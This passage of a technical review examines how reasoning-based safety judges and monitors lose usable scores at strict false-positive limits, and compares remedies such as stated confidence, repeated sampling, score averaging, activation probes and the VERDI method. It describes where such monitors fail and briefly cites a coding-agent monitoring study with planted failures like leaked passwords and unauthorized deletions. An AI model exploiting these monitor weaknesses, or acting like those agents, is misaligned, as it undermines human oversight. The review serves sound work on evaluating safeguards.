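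LeanGuard is a third model, a fast classifier with 395 million parameters. Its F1 was 82.90, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning judge.

This gap is close to the one Chegini and colleagues measured, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning because LeanGuard and the reasoning judge also differ in architecture, size and pretraining. Comparing the two Llama copies' recall at a 1% false-positive rate would have isolated that effect, but Na compares them only by F1.

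### ResponseGuard and the saturated score

A month later the same author published *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, which extends the argument to judges that read images as well as text. It introduces ResponseGuard, a fast classifier with 2 billion parameters, and compares it with GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning judge with 3 billion.

The reasoning judge gave scores of 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, it kept "only about ten percent of its recall", which could mean a recall of 10% or a tenth of its default recall. If some scores were 1 only because software rounded them, the log-odds might still separate those inputs, so it would help to save the logits when repeating the test.

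ResponseGuard's scores were spread out and well calibrated, but the paper doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at 1% false positives, so it's unclear how much the more spread-out scores help at that limit. Spread-out scores also still need a suitable threshold. In a test that checked answers sentence by sentence as a model wrote them, a threshold of 0.5 interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

The difference in speed is much clearer. The reasoning judge wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.12 seconds on one graphics card, while ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds, about 150 times less. ResponseGuard's F1 was slightly higher on responses (77.31 against 76.56) and lower on prompts (75.91 against 78.71), where the gap came mostly from prompts with images. The two judges have different underlying models and training objectives, and the paper acknowledges that this is not a controlled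 test of reasoning.

### Does the model decide before it reasons?

Na argues in both papers that the reasoning chain merely justifies a verdict the model has already reached. The main evidence comes from resampling the chain. When Na had the text judge write several new chains for the same input and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for 5.08% of inputs. For GuardReasoner-VL, two chains for the same input led to different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Longer chains were also no more accurate than short ones.

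These figures show that different chains for one input usually reach the same verdict, but not that the model would have given that verdict without a chain. For example, a judge might mention scams every time it reasoned about the YouTube request, and so reach the same verdict in every sample, but reach a different one without reasoning. When Chegini and colleagues turned reasoning on, Llama-3-8B changed its verdict on 768 harmless texts, which suggests that the chain does affect the verdict. However, Na's model was trained on chains written to fit a label and theirs was not, so the same may not hold for Na's.

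Na's more direct evidence comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe gave the "harmful" class a confidence of about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning chain and at the verdict. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora found a similar result in open models that answer requests rather than judge them. A probe on the first token of thinking could already predict whether the model would refuse.

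Resampling also tests the earlier explanation of the score. In the example with 70% and 30%, the judge's doubt appeared as disagreement between chains. If nearly all chains for an input reach the same verdict, resampling can recover little doubt of this kind. Most of the information missing from the score must then have been lost within each chain, as the reasoning turned a mild leaning into near certainty.

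### Where reasoning helps

A chain of thought that a model writes from the text alone adds no new information about it. Na concedes that the chain can make the answer easier to compute, as it does in arithmetic. Whether it helps a judge should therefore depend on how much reasoning the decision requires.

Chegini and colleagues' second task supports this. The models had to detect hallucinations, here meaning answers that the supplied documents don't support. The results for QwQ-32B vary widely between benchmarks:

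| Benchmark | Accuracy with / without reasoning | Recall at 1% with / without | Recall at 5% with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | 94.8% / 85.1% | 70.6% / 26.6% | 94.4% / 69.8% |
| FinanceBench | 89.5% / 60.2% | 15.8% / 10.2% | 53.4% / 19.0% |
| DROP | 80.4% / 54.7% | 6.4% / 7.0% | 18.0% / 11.2% |
| HaluEval | 86.1% / 84.8% | 45.9% / 66.2% | 77.5% / 77.0% |
| PubMedQA | 83.7% / 89.6% | 23.6% / 54.0% | 61.6% / 78.2% |

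FinanceBench asks about company accounts, and DROP requires counting and arithmetic. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B did little better than chance on either dataset. With reasoning, it did much better at the default threshold, and it still did better on both datasets at a 5% false-positive rate.

CovidQA is the clearest success at a 1% false-positive limit. With reasoning, the default false-positive rate there was only 2.4%, so the operator had to remove little more than half of the false alarms and kept most of the correct flags. This suggests that if a reasoning judge's default verdicts already meet the limit, the operator can use them as they are, even if the score is useless. On the safety benchmarks, QwQ-32B's lowest default false-positive rate with reasoning was 5.2%, well above the 1% limit.

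Ordinary moderation may be too easy for reasoning to help much. Na found that a single direction in LeanGuard's internal activations separates harmful from harmless inputs with an area under the curve of 0.926. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply or require looking something up. A simple example would be a rule that allows questions about drug doses unless the user has earlier mentioned self-harm. The benchmarks contain few cases of this kind.

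Reasoning may also help with ambiguous prompts. Islam and colleagues built ARBITER, a judge that writes the best case for a harmless reading, then the best case for a harmful one, and compares them. Unlike the prompt that Chegini and colleagues tried, this procedure is part of the judge's training, and the model writes both cases without being given the label. ARBITER outperformed earlier judges on three benchmarks, but the comparison uses F1, so its performance at a strict false-positive limit is unknown.

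### Small test sets and wrong labels

Recall at a 1% false-positive limit can depend on very few texts. The AegisSafety percentages are consistent with a set of 127 harmless prompts, so the limit allows one false positive, and the score of the second-highest harmless prompt determines recall. K2-Think's recall on this benchmark was higher with reasoning (40.9%) than without (28.4%), but one unusual prompt could explain the difference. The same caution applies to the experiment on arguing both sides, which used only this benchmark. Chegini and colleagues also report the fine-tuned model's recall at 0.1% false positives, which was 3.7% with reasoning and 19.8% without. On AegisSafety and XSTest, that limit allows no false positives. The averages over nine benchmarks are more reliable, and the loss from reasoning is too large and too consistent across them to be chance.

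Wrong labels are harder to rule out. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful texts and 1,000 labelled harmless, but 20 of the second group are really harmful. A perfect judge would score those 20 as highly as the other harmful texts. A 1% false-positive limit allows only 10 of them above the threshold, so the judge's measured recall would be about 50%. A judge that missed those 20 violations could have higher measured recall.

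Both modes are scored against the same labels, so label errors explain the gap only if reasoning is better at spotting mislabelled texts, which is possible. On SafeRLHF, none of the three models that reason by default got above 71% accuracy in either mode, which suggests that its labels are hard to reproduce. The YouTube request shows that at least some of the confident false positives are real mistakes rather than label errors. Someone would have to reread the highest-scoring texts labelled harmless to find out how many.

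### Newer and larger models

The safety models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most date from 2024 or 2025. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also tentatively reports that more reasoning can raise confidence faster than accuracy, but mainly in small models. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison at a 1% false-positive rate with a frontier model from 2026.

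One obstacle is that some model interfaces don't return token log-probabilities. For this reason, *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) could measure only accuracy for Claude models.

The closest evidence comes from a different task, citation checking. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning at high effort. Reasoning raised recall on the hard cases from 64.0% to 82.0%, while the false-positive rate barely changed, from 14.6% to 14.4%. This gain came at a loose operating point, where reasoning also tended to help Chegini and colleagues' models. The lowest false-positive rate among the fourteen configurations was 5.4%, for Claude Opus 4.6, so an operator with a 1% limit would still have needed a usable score to meet it.

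## Can stated confidence or repeated sampling give a reasoning judge a usable score?

A reasoning judge's token score may be useless at a strict false-positive limit, or unavailable because the provider doesn't return token probabilities. The operator can instead ask the judge to state its confidence, or run it several times and count how often it answers "unsafe". Stated confidence often fails at a 1% limit because too many inputs get the same number. Repeated sampling can lower the false-positive rate, but not below the share of harmless inputs that the judge flags every time.

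### Stated confidence at a 1% limit

Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence in its verdict from 0 to 100, where 100 meant absolute certainty. A "safe" verdict with a confidence of 90 therefore has to be converted into a harm score of 0.10.

The table gives recall at 1% false positives for stated confidence and for the token score from the same prompt:

| Benchmark | Token score, no reasoning | Token score, reasoning | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, reasoning |
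|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafety | 39.7% | 31.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 23.2% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 29.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 7.4% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ToxicChat | 46.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| WildGuard prompts | 54.1% | 33.4% | 35.4% | 36.6% |
| WildGuard responses | 21.1% | 13.8% | 0% | 7.2% |
| XSTest | 94.9% | 73.1% | 0% | 42.3% |
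| Weighted average | 30.6% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence had a third of the token score's recall. With reasoning, it nearly matched the token score on average and beat it on three benchmarks, mainly because reasoning had made the token score much worse. Stated confidence still had zero recall on four benchmarks with reasoning and on five without.

Tied scores can explain the zero recall figures, as in the isotonic regression example. Suppose a judge gives its highest score to 500 of 1,000 harmful texts and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. The strictest threshold that flags anything then has 50% recall at a 2% false-positive rate, so recall at a 1% limit is zero. If only 8 harmless texts had received the top score, recall at that limit would have been 50%. On AegisSafety, where the limit allows one false positive, two harmless prompts with the top score are enough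 to reduce recall to zero.

Chegini and colleagues also blame the small number of values, because the two scores otherwise ranked texts in much the same order. The Spearman correlation between the scores, which measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. But a high correlation is weak evidence that two scores perform similarly at a strict threshold. For example, a score that is different for every text has a correlation of 0.87 with a bare verdict of "unsafe" for the top half and "safe" for the bottom half, yet the verdict has only one useful operating point.

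The prompt's wording may also have made the scores worse. One of its sample answers was an "unsafe" verdict with a confidence of 15, which converts to a lower harm score than a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 80. Asking directly for the probability of harm avoids the conversion.

### How few numbers models write

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that each of about 40,000 emails was phishing. Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, and neither gave any between 0.3 and 0.7. BERT, a small, fast classifier that they had fine-tuned on such emails, produced 1,176 different values.

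They then set a threshold for each of several false-positive limits, using 2,000 legitimate emails reserved for the purpose (a method called conformal calibration). The next table shows recall on the test emails:

| False-positive limit | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 56.4% | 4.0% | 96.8% |
| 0.5% | 56.4% | 72.9% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 56.4% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
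| 10% | 95.3% | 97.0% | 100% |

GPT-4o has one operating point with 0.1% false positives and the next with 1.5%. An operator with a 1% limit has to use the first, which leaves most of the permitted false positives unused. Claude has an operating point at 0.8%, so its stated probability works well with a 1% limit but fails almost completely at 0.1%. The positions of these points are largely luck, and an operator can't change them. BERT's lead in recall partly reflects its training on these sources, but its results also change smoothly with the limit.

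Newer models also concentrate their stated confidence on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

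Changing the scale helps only a little. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, but the 0 to 20 scale has at most 21 levels. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models still gave numbers near the top instead of using the whole range.

Asking a model for more decimal places can make its score worse. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested this with six combinations of model and dataset. The extra digits were noise, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell in all six. For GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, it fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

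Across 25 combinations of nine models and three non-safety datasets, Sun and colleagues also found that stated confidence usually ranked cases well despite having few levels. The number of levels ranged from 1 to 13, with a median of 6, and in the median combination 58% of inputs shared the most common level. These counts treat a confident "yes" and a confident "no" as the same level, so a score for harm could have up to twice as many.

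### Recovering detail from the digits

If the provider returns token probabilities, an operator can get many more values from a stated number. Before the judge writes "95", it assigns a probability to every digit that could come first, and then to every digit that could come second. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, replace each written digit with its expected value:

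confidence = 10 × Σ d × P(first digit = d) + Σ d × P(second digit = d)

Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is 5 with probability 0.7, 0 with 0.2 and 8 with 0.1. The expected first digit is 8.8, which contributes 88, and the expected second digit is 4.3, so the judge's "95" becomes 92.3. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. The prompt should also limit the scale to 99, because the formula uses only the first two digits and would turn "100" into 10.

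With Qwen3-32B on four ordinary classification datasets, the method increased the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630 per dataset, without an additional call. But the area under the ROC curve for telling right verdicts from wrong ones rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the extra values hardly improved the ranking. Merdjanovska and colleagues did not measure recall at a strict false-positive limit. The method still seems worth testing on reasoning judges, because the digits may still reflect some uncertainty that the verdict word no longer does.

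### Severity ratings from 1 to 10

A judge can also rate how serious a violation is. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, a July 2026 study by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, 16 models rated 2,904 AI coding-agent sessions on a severity scale from 1 to 10. The researchers had planted failures in the sessions, such as leaked passwords and unauthorized deletions. They compared the ratings with reference ratings from a more elaborate system of several models, which was told what had been planted.

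The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference. Thinking before rating improved the smaller models' rankings but hardly changed those of the frontier models, perhaps because every judge had to write a detailed justification anyway.

The models used the scale very differently. In one session with a reference rating of 2, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. Opus 4.8 rated the session 3, GPT-5.5 rated it 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano rated it 8. A threshold of 7 would flag the session with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 Nano as the judge, but not with Opus 4.8.

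Apollo Research chose ratings so that users could set their own thresholds, but its study doesn't report recall or false-positive rates. With only ten possible ratings, many cases are likely to get the same one, as with stated confidence.

### Counting repeated verdicts

A reasoning judge's probability of "unsafe" is an average over all the chains of reasoning it might write. An operator can estimate this average by running the judge K times with random sampling and taking the fraction of "unsafe" verdicts. This score has K + 1 possible values, so 5 runs give 6 values and 20 runs give 21.

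Let q(x) be the chance that a single run flags input x. The runs are independent, so the chance that all K of them flag it is q(x)ᴷ. Requiring a unanimous verdict is the strictest threshold that still flags anything. It produces the lowest operating point above zero:

false-positive rate = average of q(x)ᴷ over harmless inputs

recall = average of q(x)ᴷ over harmful inputs

An input that the judge flags half the time has a 3% chance of five "unsafe" verdicts in a row and about one chance in a million of twenty. At q = 0.9, the chances are 59% and 12%. The table applies this to an invented judge and shows how much each group of harmless inputs adds to the false-positive rate:

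| Chance of a flag in one run | Share of harmless inputs | One run | All of 5 runs | All of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | 8.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% |

Repeated sampling removes nearly all the false positives that depended on an unlucky chain, but none from the group with q = 1, because 1ᴷ is 1 for any K. Those inputs keep the false-positive rate at 2% or higher, so this judge can't meet a 1% limit however many times it runs. If only 0.5% of harmless inputs belonged to that group and the other 1.5% moved to the first row, the rate would be 1.9% with five runs and 0.7% with twenty, which is within the limit.

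Requiring every run to flag an input also lowers recall. If the judge always flags 70% of harmful inputs, flags another 20% nine times in ten and flags the last 10% half the time, recall drops from 93% with one run to 82% with five and 72% with twenty.

Repeated sampling probably can't bring the false-positive rate of most existing safety judges below 1%. On the safety benchmarks, QwQ-32B flagged about 17% of harmless texts after reasoning. Its rate could fall below 1% only if fewer than one in seventeen of those texts were flagged in every sample. But when Na resampled a reasoning judge's chains of thought and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs.

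Judges vary more on other tasks. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three models three times each on identical prompts. When Qwen3-32B had to choose the better of two chatbots' answers, it gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61% of the time. Repeated sampling can help more when judgements vary, but the gains were still modest. When Qwen checked whether summaries were accurate, a majority vote of three runs raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad summaries) from 79.4% to 80.6%.

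### Majority votes and unanimous votes

Most research on repeated sampling uses a majority vote, which can increase false positives. If a judge flags a harmless input 60% of the time, a majority of five runs flags it 68% of the time, and adding more runs pushes that figure towards 100%. Requiring all five runs to flag it lowers the rate to 8%.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents the same effect in small models answering hard science questions. On most of the questions, a majority vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single answer. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select it.

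Reasoning may make a model's mistakes more repetitive. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off across five question-answering benchmarks. With reasoning, a model's wrong answers were more alike, which makes them harder to outvote. But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, and the study found no clear overall penalty for voting. This gives some support to the idea of a high floor in reasoning judges, but the evidence comes from question answering rather than safety judging.

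*Mind the Gap* (2026) provides a closer test. Its judge looks for attacks on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals that carry executable code. An attacker can describe a proposal as harmless while its code does something else, so the judge reasons about whether the description matches the code.

With one run, the judge caught 93.2% of malicious proposals. A majority vote of three runs raised this to 97.7%, and using five or seven runs did not raise it further. The published percentages fit a set of 44 malicious and 100 legitimate proposals, so the vote caught two more attacks. Voting barely changed the number of false positives. One run flagged 16 legitimate proposals, and the larger votes flagged about 15 or 16. Requiring all runs to agree before flagging a proposal might have cleared more of them, but the study did not test this. Nobody seems to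 have published the recall of a repeatedly sampled safety judge at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting

An operator who can read token probabilities doesn't have to reduce each run to a verdict. Averaging the probability of "unsafe" over the runs keeps differences that counting discards, as two invented inputs show:

| Input | Probability of "unsafe" in five runs | Verdicts | Average |
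|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.999, 0.998, 0.999, 0.997, 0.999 | 5 of 5 | 0.998 |
| Harmless | 0.98, 0.61, 0.95, 0.99, 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.85 |

Counting gives both inputs the top score, while averaging allows a threshold between them. Averaging can therefore get below the floor if the harmless inputs in the top group have lower probabilities than the harmful ones, but after a chain of reasoning they often don't. If a judge's probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1, as GuardReasoner-VL's are, averaging is almost the same as counting.

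Log-odds avoid the rounding, but averaging them can let extreme scores outweigh a disagreement. An input with four chains at +12 and one at −9 averages 7.8, so it ranks above an input with five chains at +7, even though one of its chains ended in a safe verdict. Averaging probabilities instead ranks the second input higher, at 0.999 against 0.80. An operator could rank by averaged probability first and use log-odds only to separate near-ties at the top.

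Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several of these methods on their classification datasets. The area under the curve is again for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and cost is relative to asking for a label alone:

| Method | Area under the curve | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting four sampled verdicts | 0.573 | 4.0× |
| Token probability, one call | 0.623 | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence, one call | 0.661 | 1.7× |
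| Expected digits, one call | 0.670 | 1.7× |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.678 | 6.8× |

Counting verdicts was the weakest method and took four times as much computation as reading the token probability once. On another measure, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, counting ranked first when the researchers joined its few points with straight lines, but last when they used steps, which reflect the thresholds an operator can actually choose. In most of these tests, the token probability was not read after a long chain of reasoning, so the methods could rank differently for a reasoning judge.

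### Averaging three stated probabilities

The best evidence that sampling helps at a strict limit comes from Bista and colleagues. They reran GPT-4o on the emails with random sampling switched on and averaged the phishing probabilities from three runs. All the results below use thresholds set for a 1% limit:

| GPT-4o score | Levels | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, sampling off | 10 | 56.4% | 0.1% |
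| One run, sampling on | 33 | 28.5% | 0.49% |
| Average of three runs, sampling on | 105 | 73.2% | 0.51% |
| One run, sampling off, ties broken at random | 10 | 80.0% | 1.1% |

Averaging raised recall from 28.5% for a single random run to 73.2%, with almost no change in false positives. That comparison overstates the benefit of averaging, because the single random run did much worse than the ordinary run with sampling off, despite having more than three times as many score levels. Randomness creates new scores but doesn't necessarily put them in a useful order. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues added random noise to stated confidences, the share of cases a model could handle within a given error limit didn't change in 17 of 18 tests.

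Averaging three runs raised recall to 73.2%, from 56.4% with sampling off, but also raised the false-positive rate to 0.51%. GPT-4o's neighbouring operating points suggest that breaking ties at random would have given a recall of about 66% at that false-positive rate, roughly seven percentage points lower. Decisions based on the average also depend partly on chance, since a second set of three runs can give the same email a different average.

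The experiment was about phishing, but 71% of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam. The two language models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o does not reason by default. The result shows that averaging can make a coarse stated score more useful, but not that it can correct the confident mistakes a judge makes after reasoning.

### Using different models

In Apollo Research's study, averaging repeated ratings from one model removed random variation but not the model's tendency to rate too harshly or too leniently. The largest models gained little from repetition because their ratings were already stable. Using a different model for the second call was almost always better than repeating the same one.

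Adding GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Averaging also makes the score finer, since two ratings from 1 to 10 have 19 possible averages and three have 28. The best combinations always included models from more than one company, since models from the same company often made the same errors. Apollo Research chose these combinations using the same data it tested them on, so the gains are probably somewhat smaller on new sessions.

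An operator with a strict limit on false positives may be able to lower the minimum achievable rate by requiring two different models to flag an input. The only unavoidable false positives are then the harmless inputs that both models always flag. Their number depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which the operator has to measure on harmless traffic.

### What sampling costs

Running a judge K times costs up to K times as much. A judge that writes 238 tokens per verdict, like GuardReasoner-VL, would write about 4,800 for twenty verdicts. A service with 10 million messages a day would need 200 million calls to judge each message twenty times. The runs can happen in parallel, so the user need not wait longer. In *Mind the Gap*, the judge took about 8.8 seconds regardless of the number of runs, while the cost rose from $0.016 for one run to $0.112 for seven.

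A unanimous vote can take far fewer runs if they happen one after another and stop at the first "safe" verdict. With the invented judge in the table, most harmless messages would need only one run, and the average would be 1.6 instead of 20. Messages that the judge always flags would still need all 20, so their users would wait the longest. Averaging can't stop early because it uses every run. A probe that reads the judge's internal activations doesn't need repeated runs.

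## What else can restore a graded score to a reasoning judge?

Sampling a reasoning judge many times takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't help with harmless inputs that the judge flags every time. Other remedies need at most one chain of reasoning per input. Researchers have measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate for two of them: averaging the scores with and without reasoning, and asking the judge for more certainty. They have tested the others on calibration, on how well they separate right verdicts from wrong ones, or on F1.

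### Averaging the scores with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues scored each input twice with the same model, once after reasoning and once without, and averaged the two scores. Averaging helped most clearly in hallucination detection. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 70.6% with reasoning alone to 79.2%.

Averaging the judge's scores with and without reasoning can restore a graded score. After a chain of reasoning, the score is usually close to 0 or 1. If s is the score without reasoning, the average is about (1 + s)/2 when the chain ends in "unsafe" and s/2 when it ends in "safe". Inputs judged unsafe after reasoning therefore rank above those judged safe, and each group is ordered by s.

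Suppose that, without reasoning, a threshold of 0.8 flags 600 of 1,000 harmful texts and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones, which exceeds a 1% false-positive limit. If reasoning clears 20 of those 30 harmless texts and 60 of the 600 harmful ones, a threshold of 0.9 on the average of the two scores flags 540 harmful texts and 10 harmless ones. Recall at 1% false positives is then 54%. The gain depends on whether reasoning clears the harmless texts that score highest without it.

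On the safety benchmarks it apparently cleared too few of them. The table gives weighted averages over the nine benchmarks:

| Model | Recall at 1%, no reasoning | Recall at 1%, averaged score | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 21.7% | 20.0% | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 31.9% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 34.3% | 78.9% | 79.2% |
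| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.6% | 33.9% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 33.0% | 81.8% | 82.2% |

Averaging restores most of the recall lost to reasoning while keeping its gain in accuracy. But an operator who cares only about recall at a 1% false-positive rate could skip the reasoning and do about as well. Chegini and colleagues report no averaged safety scores for their fine-tuned judge or for the three models that reason by default, where reasoning lowered recall the most.

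The extra run without reasoning is a single pass, so it adds little to the cost of running a reasoning judge. It can even save money by letting the operator skip the reasoning for some inputs. In the example, these are the inputs with s below 0.8, which cannot reach an average of 0.9.

### Asking the judge for more certainty

Chegini and colleagues also told the judge to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a certain percentage sure, trying thresholds from 60% to 99%. With reasoning, asking for 90% certainty on ToxicChat raised recall at 1% false positives from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Without reasoning, the instruction brought smaller gains or none.

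They suggest that a reasoning judge can weigh the requirement while it writes. A chain of reasoning that would have ended in "unsafe" because of a vague concern may instead end in "safe", which removes a confident false positive from the top of the ranking. K2-Think's 55.0% exceeds the 49.4% it reached without reasoning in their main experiment, which used a different prompt. Across the datasets, however, the models did better without reasoning.

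An operator can try this by adding one sentence to the prompt. The best percentage varied with the model and dataset, so the operator should choose it on one labelled sample and measure recall on another.

### Reading the judge's activations

A reasoning judge's internal activations may still differ between clear and close cases even when the probability of its verdict word is saturated. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to estimate reasoning judges' uncertainty from these activations.

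The judge writes its reasoning, including any doubts, and then its verdict. The probe takes the last token's activations from a middle layer, such as layer 16 for the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter judges. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a confidence c that the verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues fitted the weights by minimizing the average of (c − y)² over 4,000 judgements, where y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

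This loss favors calibrated probabilities. If the judge is right in 70% of a group of cases that the probe can't distinguish, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7.

They compared the probe with stated confidence and with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority. The probe needed one run of the judge, about a tenth of the computation for the vote. The table gives expected calibration error for two of the eight judges:

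| Test | Judge | Stated confidence | Ten-sample vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Llama 70B | 13.1% | 20.2% | 2.5% |
| Correctness | Qwen 32B | 10.8% | 13.7% | 2.8% |
| Human preference | Llama 70B | 12.1% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| Human preference | Qwen 32B | 19.4% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 14.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 10.7% | 19.8% | 5.9% |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 4.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
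| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The probe's training data came from the same collection as the correctness and preference tests, but included nothing from JudgeBench or RewardBench. RewardBench is easy, and both judges are right about 90% of the time, so the usual overconfidence of stated ratings did little harm there, while the probe's cautious estimates hurt its results.

In all four tests, the judge picks the better of two answers. Some RewardBench questions concern safety, but the judge doesn't have to decide in any of the tests whether a single text breaks a policy.

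Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the probe's cautious confidence estimates would suit uses where false positives are a serious problem, but they did not measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Caution would help only if the probe also ranked inputs better, and the evidence that it does is weak. On JudgeBench, the probe's area under the curve for telling right verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. It beat every alternative for five of the judges, but never by more than 0.02.

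The most confident verdicts matter most at a strict threshold, and the probe looked better on these. Verdicts that the probe assigned high confidence were right more often than verdicts with equally high stated confidence. But the probe assigned high confidence to fewer verdicts, and a fair comparison would keep the same number of verdicts from each method.

For a safety judge, training the probe on whether the text is harmful would be simpler than training it on whether the verdict is right. The operator should also use the probe's raw output. Radharapu and colleagues clip it to the range 0 to 1, so all outputs above 1 are tied, as are all those below 0. The method needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations, which providers of hosted models rarely give. The probe may also need retraining whenever the judge changes.

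### Checking the reasoning against the verdict

If the provider hides both the activations and the token probabilities, the operator still has the text that the judge wrote. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, use it to estimate whether a verdict is right. Their judge lists the claims in a text, checks each against a source document and combines the results into a verdict. VERDI then computes three main signals from the written analysis, without running the judge again:

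- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that support its final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims that fall on the majority side.
- Evidence grounding is the share of quoted passages that really appear in the source, weighted by their length.

VERDI also counts words, quotations, negations and hedges such as "however". A logistic regression fitted on labelled verdicts converts the seven numbers into a confidence score.

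The next table gives the area under the curve for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini returns no token probabilities when it reasons.

| Test | GPT-4.1-mini, token probability | GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI | GPT-5.4-mini, VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.755 |
| FEVER (general facts) | 0.523 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| SciFact (biomedical claims) | 0.511 | 0.910 | 0.798 |

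Over 99% of GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities were above 0.999. On SummEval, they tended to be higher when the judge was wrong than when it was right.

Contradictions between reasoning and verdict explain only part of VERDI's success. In a separate comparison on FEVER, alignment alone reached 0.529, barely above chance, and the simple word and quotation counts reached 0.690. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the intermediate conclusions supported the wrong verdict. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that no check of the finished text can catch these errors.

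Many of a safety judge's confident false positives are probably of this kind. VERDI might flag the chain about the YouTube script, which changed direction at the word "However". But GuardReasoner was trained on chains that each support a known label, so its mistaken chains may well look consistent too.

Alignment can also be low when the verdict is correct. Qi and colleagues give the example of a judge that checks three claims about a job applicant, confirms two, finds no support for the third and rejects the text. Their formula gives an alignment of 1/3, because only one of the three steps supports the rejection (they print 2/3, apparently a miscount). The verdict is still right, because one invented claim is enough to reject the text. Similarly, one dangerous paragraph makes a text unsafe even if the rest are harmless.

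VERDI's results all come from tests that check facts or the quality of generated text, mostly at loose operating points. On three of the internal checks at Indeed, the job-search company where Qi and colleagues work, sending 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts to reviewers would have caught 71% to 88% of its errors. On a check for exaggerated promises, which is closer to moderation because it involves no list of facts, GPT-4.1-mini's VERDI score was worse than chance, at 0.459. No published test shows how VERDI would rank a safety judge's flags at a 1% limit.

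### Training a judge to reason only when it helps

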